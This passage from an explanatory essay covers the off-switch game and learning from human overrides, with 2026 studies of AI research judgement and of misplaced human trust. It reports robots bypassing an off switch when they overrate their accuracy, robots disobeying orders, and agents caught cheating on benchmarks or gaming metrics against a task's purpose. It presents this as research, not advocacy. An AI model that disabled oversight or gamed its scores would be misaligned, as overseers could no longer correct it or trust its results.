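which beats 2 only when q is below 0.4. That is also the chance that the robot would be wrong to act. The two thresholds match whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, so a robot that is 95% sure of its action should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

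When an action could cause a large loss, a robot should wait for a person's decision even if that person is quite unreliable. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise, and the person errs with probability q. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.5 and waiting has an expected value of 9.5 − 14.5q, so the robot should wait if q is less than about 34%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their formula, the person allows the action with probability

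1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person makes the wrong decision 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about once in 22,000 times when 100 are. This is reasonable if the person can see what is at stake. It is much less so for an engineer approving a small change to an electricity grid's safety thresholds, where the danger may be invisible until the blackout.

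Sometimes the robot clearly shouldn't defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### Learning from a long record of orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to many rounds. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Every action has a list of features, and the goal is the set of weights the person gives to those features. The robot estimates these weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best on its estimate.

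The researchers define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra value the robot produces compared with simply following orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on the best estimate of the weights never does worse on average than obeying, and does better if the person sometimes errs. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can infer the goal from a long record of orders because the mistakes vary while the goal stays the same.

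In the long run the robot obeys only the orders that are right, and the person's orders come to serve mainly as data. This helps people whose errors are random. But the model assumes that the goal never changes, so if people change their minds after a thousand consistent orders, the robot will at first treat the new orders as mistakes.

A more serious problem arises when the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a system describes patients only by predicted cost and number of diagnoses, both on a scale from 1 to 3. One patient scores 1 on both, another 2 on both and another 3 on both, and a doctor chooses the one in the middle. No weights rank that patient above both of the others. The patient with the 3s ranks first if the two weights add up to more than zero, the patient with the 1s ranks first if they add up to less, and all three tie if they cancel out. The system will treat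 the doctor's choice as a mistake, although the doctor may have chosen that patient because of untreated illness, which isn't on the list.

An override is most valuable in this situation because the doctor knows about an omitted payoff. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

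They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. A robot that picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable will follow its first order if any weights could justify it. It can therefore obey its first ten orders, then check whether weights fitted to each order alone would lead to the same action. If they often wouldn't, the list is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots that did this outperformed robots without the check when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

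However, the check is less reliable when the list of features is long, because some combination of weights can fit almost any order. A system that records hundreds of facts about each patient could pass the check and still lack the one that matters.

### Why deference isn't guaranteed

In the off-switch game, deferring to people follows from the robot's uncertainty, so nobody has to add it as a separate rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that this will always work. First, an AI system might not value learning. The game's result parallels a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, but that theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and update beliefs in the standard way, and a trained system may not do either. Second, a system may value learning but doubt that it would learn what people really want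 by deferring to them.

The earlier example shows how much such doubt can reduce the payoff. If the person errs only 10% of the time, waiting yields 5. If the robot wrongly believes that the person errs 45% of the time, it expects waiting to yield 1.5, so it acts at once and gets 2. The robot's choice depends on its belief about the person, and the person can't correct that belief with a switch the robot has already bypassed.

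A related limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot in their game can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

This shows that uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to make a system safe to override, though not that uncertain systems will usually resist being switched off. Developers therefore also need safeguards that still work when the system's estimate of people is wrong.

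### How well AI could judge in 2026

Under the rule for equal stakes, a system should defer to a person if it is wrong more often than they are. In 2026, AI safety researchers tested AI both on tasks with a numerical score and on tasks that depend on judgement, which provides a useful comparison.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, to reduce in small language models. Public benchmarks already existed for each. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and seeing the scores. Each score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a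 third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the people 20%. The agents' best methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

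Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because scores are noisy. The agents also pursued goals that people had already turned into benchmarks. When they had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to others. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a monitor caught agents cheating, for example by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

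Choosing which research to do is much harder to score. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models were all close to chance, including Claude Opus 4.8, which powered the agents that had beaten the experts.

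Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

If the figures of 60% and 77% are right, they fit the off-switch example closely. Suppose a good project is worth +10 and a bad one −10, and the AI picks a good one 60% of the time. Running its choices unchecked yields an average of 2, while letting a researcher who errs 23% of the time veto them yields 3.7. But the AI will wait for the researcher only if it doesn't greatly overestimate its own accuracy. If it estimated that it was right 90% of the time, it would calculate an average of 8 from acting alone and 6.7 from waiting, so it would bypass the researcher and get 2 instead of 3.7.

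### Why the contrast isn't conclusive

The two studies are consistent with the idea that AI has overtaken people at pursuing a measurable proxy while people still understand the goal better, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. The agents had dozens of attempts and saw a score after each, whereas the models in *TASTE* had no such feedback. People might also do badly on the first task and well on the second because only the first rewarded repeated trials.

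The answer key in *TASTE* is uncertain too. It records which proposal a researcher preferred, and a proposal that researchers like may still not produce useful results. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals that addressed the same question. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected partly because agreement was likely. With so few pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten points. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

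Some of the models' errors arose because they used a proposal's responsiveness to its question as a proxy for the quality of the research. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals addressed the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A developer may be able to correct the models' reliance on this proxy.

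Other tests of research judgement give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human experts with less than half the computing. So models can show good judgement when someone else has chosen the problem and the score. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' proposals matched the broad directions researchers went on to pursue, but matched their concrete approaches far less well. Predicting what researchers will publish is only a proxy for having good ideas, since an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

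Another part of *TASTE* provides the most direct evidence on learning a goal from people's decisions. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences before testing them on new pairs, which helped some models and not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A system that learns from overrides in this way might predict a doctor's habits without learning why the doctor overrode the model. It would then repeat the doctor's favouritism as readily as the doctor's concern for untreated illness.

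For now, people have to choose what the agents should maximise, as frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. They also have to notice when they chose badly, which can be difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which agents produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes per run. The agents often improved a metric while missing the spirit of the task, and researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automating safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

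### Instructions as evidence of what people want

Developers have nevertheless begun to ask models for more judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. On this view, models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that.

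A coding agent could treat a request much as the robot in Milli and colleagues' model treats an order, as evidence of what the person wants. If a user asks the agent to make every test pass, the request is good evidence that the user wants a working program and poor evidence that the user wants a lookup table of the expected outputs. An agent that understood the purpose of the tests would avoid that kind of proxy failure without anyone having to forbid it.

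In the off-switch game, the robot accepts correction only while it expects to benefit from the person's knowledge. OpenAI's Model Spec instead places the model's judgement within firm boundaries and under human oversight. A model that followed it would therefore accept correction even when it was confident that the person was wrong. This loses some of the benefit of autonomy but protects people when the model's confidence is misplaced.

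Writing this down doesn't ensure a model will do it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, but it describes the failure the new guidance is meant to prevent.

### When people assume that the AI agrees with them

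A system that learns from overrides also learns from their absence. If a doctor accepts a recommendation, the system may treat its estimate of the goal as correct. But people often accept a recommendation because they wrongly assume that the AI is optimising for what they want.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested this assumption in a laboratory. Participants made economic choices involving risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategy. None had a single correct answer for everybody. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming close. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

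Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI, tending to predict that it would make the same choices they did. They did this about as much when predicting other people's choices, but those predictions were considerably more accurate. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. But people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same model, so some of them will be wrong.

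Because of this misperception, a better-aligned AI can leave people worse off. Suppose the harm from a decision is the square of its distance from what the user wants, and the effort of deciding well without help is as bad for the user as 4 points of harm. The AI's choice is 9 units away, but the user perceives only a third of that distance. The user therefore expects 3² = 9 points of harm from the AI's choice and decides alone, losing 4 points. If the developer then reduces the distance to 3 units, the user expects only 1 point of harm and lets the AI decide, but actually loses 9 points, more than twice as much as before.

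He and colleagues derive this possibility from a theoretical model, and their experiment didn't measure how often it happens. In the same model, people who project their own tastes onto the AI may be better off with unusual tastes, because they are less likely to delegate by mistake.

Misplaced trust also distorts what a system learns from people. In the earlier example, the robot's action is good with probability 0.6. If the person checks only half of the robot's proposals and lets the rest through, every good action goes ahead, but so do half of the bad ones. Waiting then yields 4 instead of 6, and only 75% of the approved actions are good. If the robot assumes that the person checked everything, it will treat every approval as proof that the action was good. It will then become too certain of the goal, and so less likely to wait for the person next time.

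To learn safely from doctors' decisions, the care programme's model would need data showing which recommendations they had really considered. The hospital could have doctors choose between some pairs of patients before seeing the model's ranking, and give those choices more weight than routine approvals. If a doctor's choice matched the ranking, it would be evidence about the goal, whereas a doctor might click "accept" only because they were busy.
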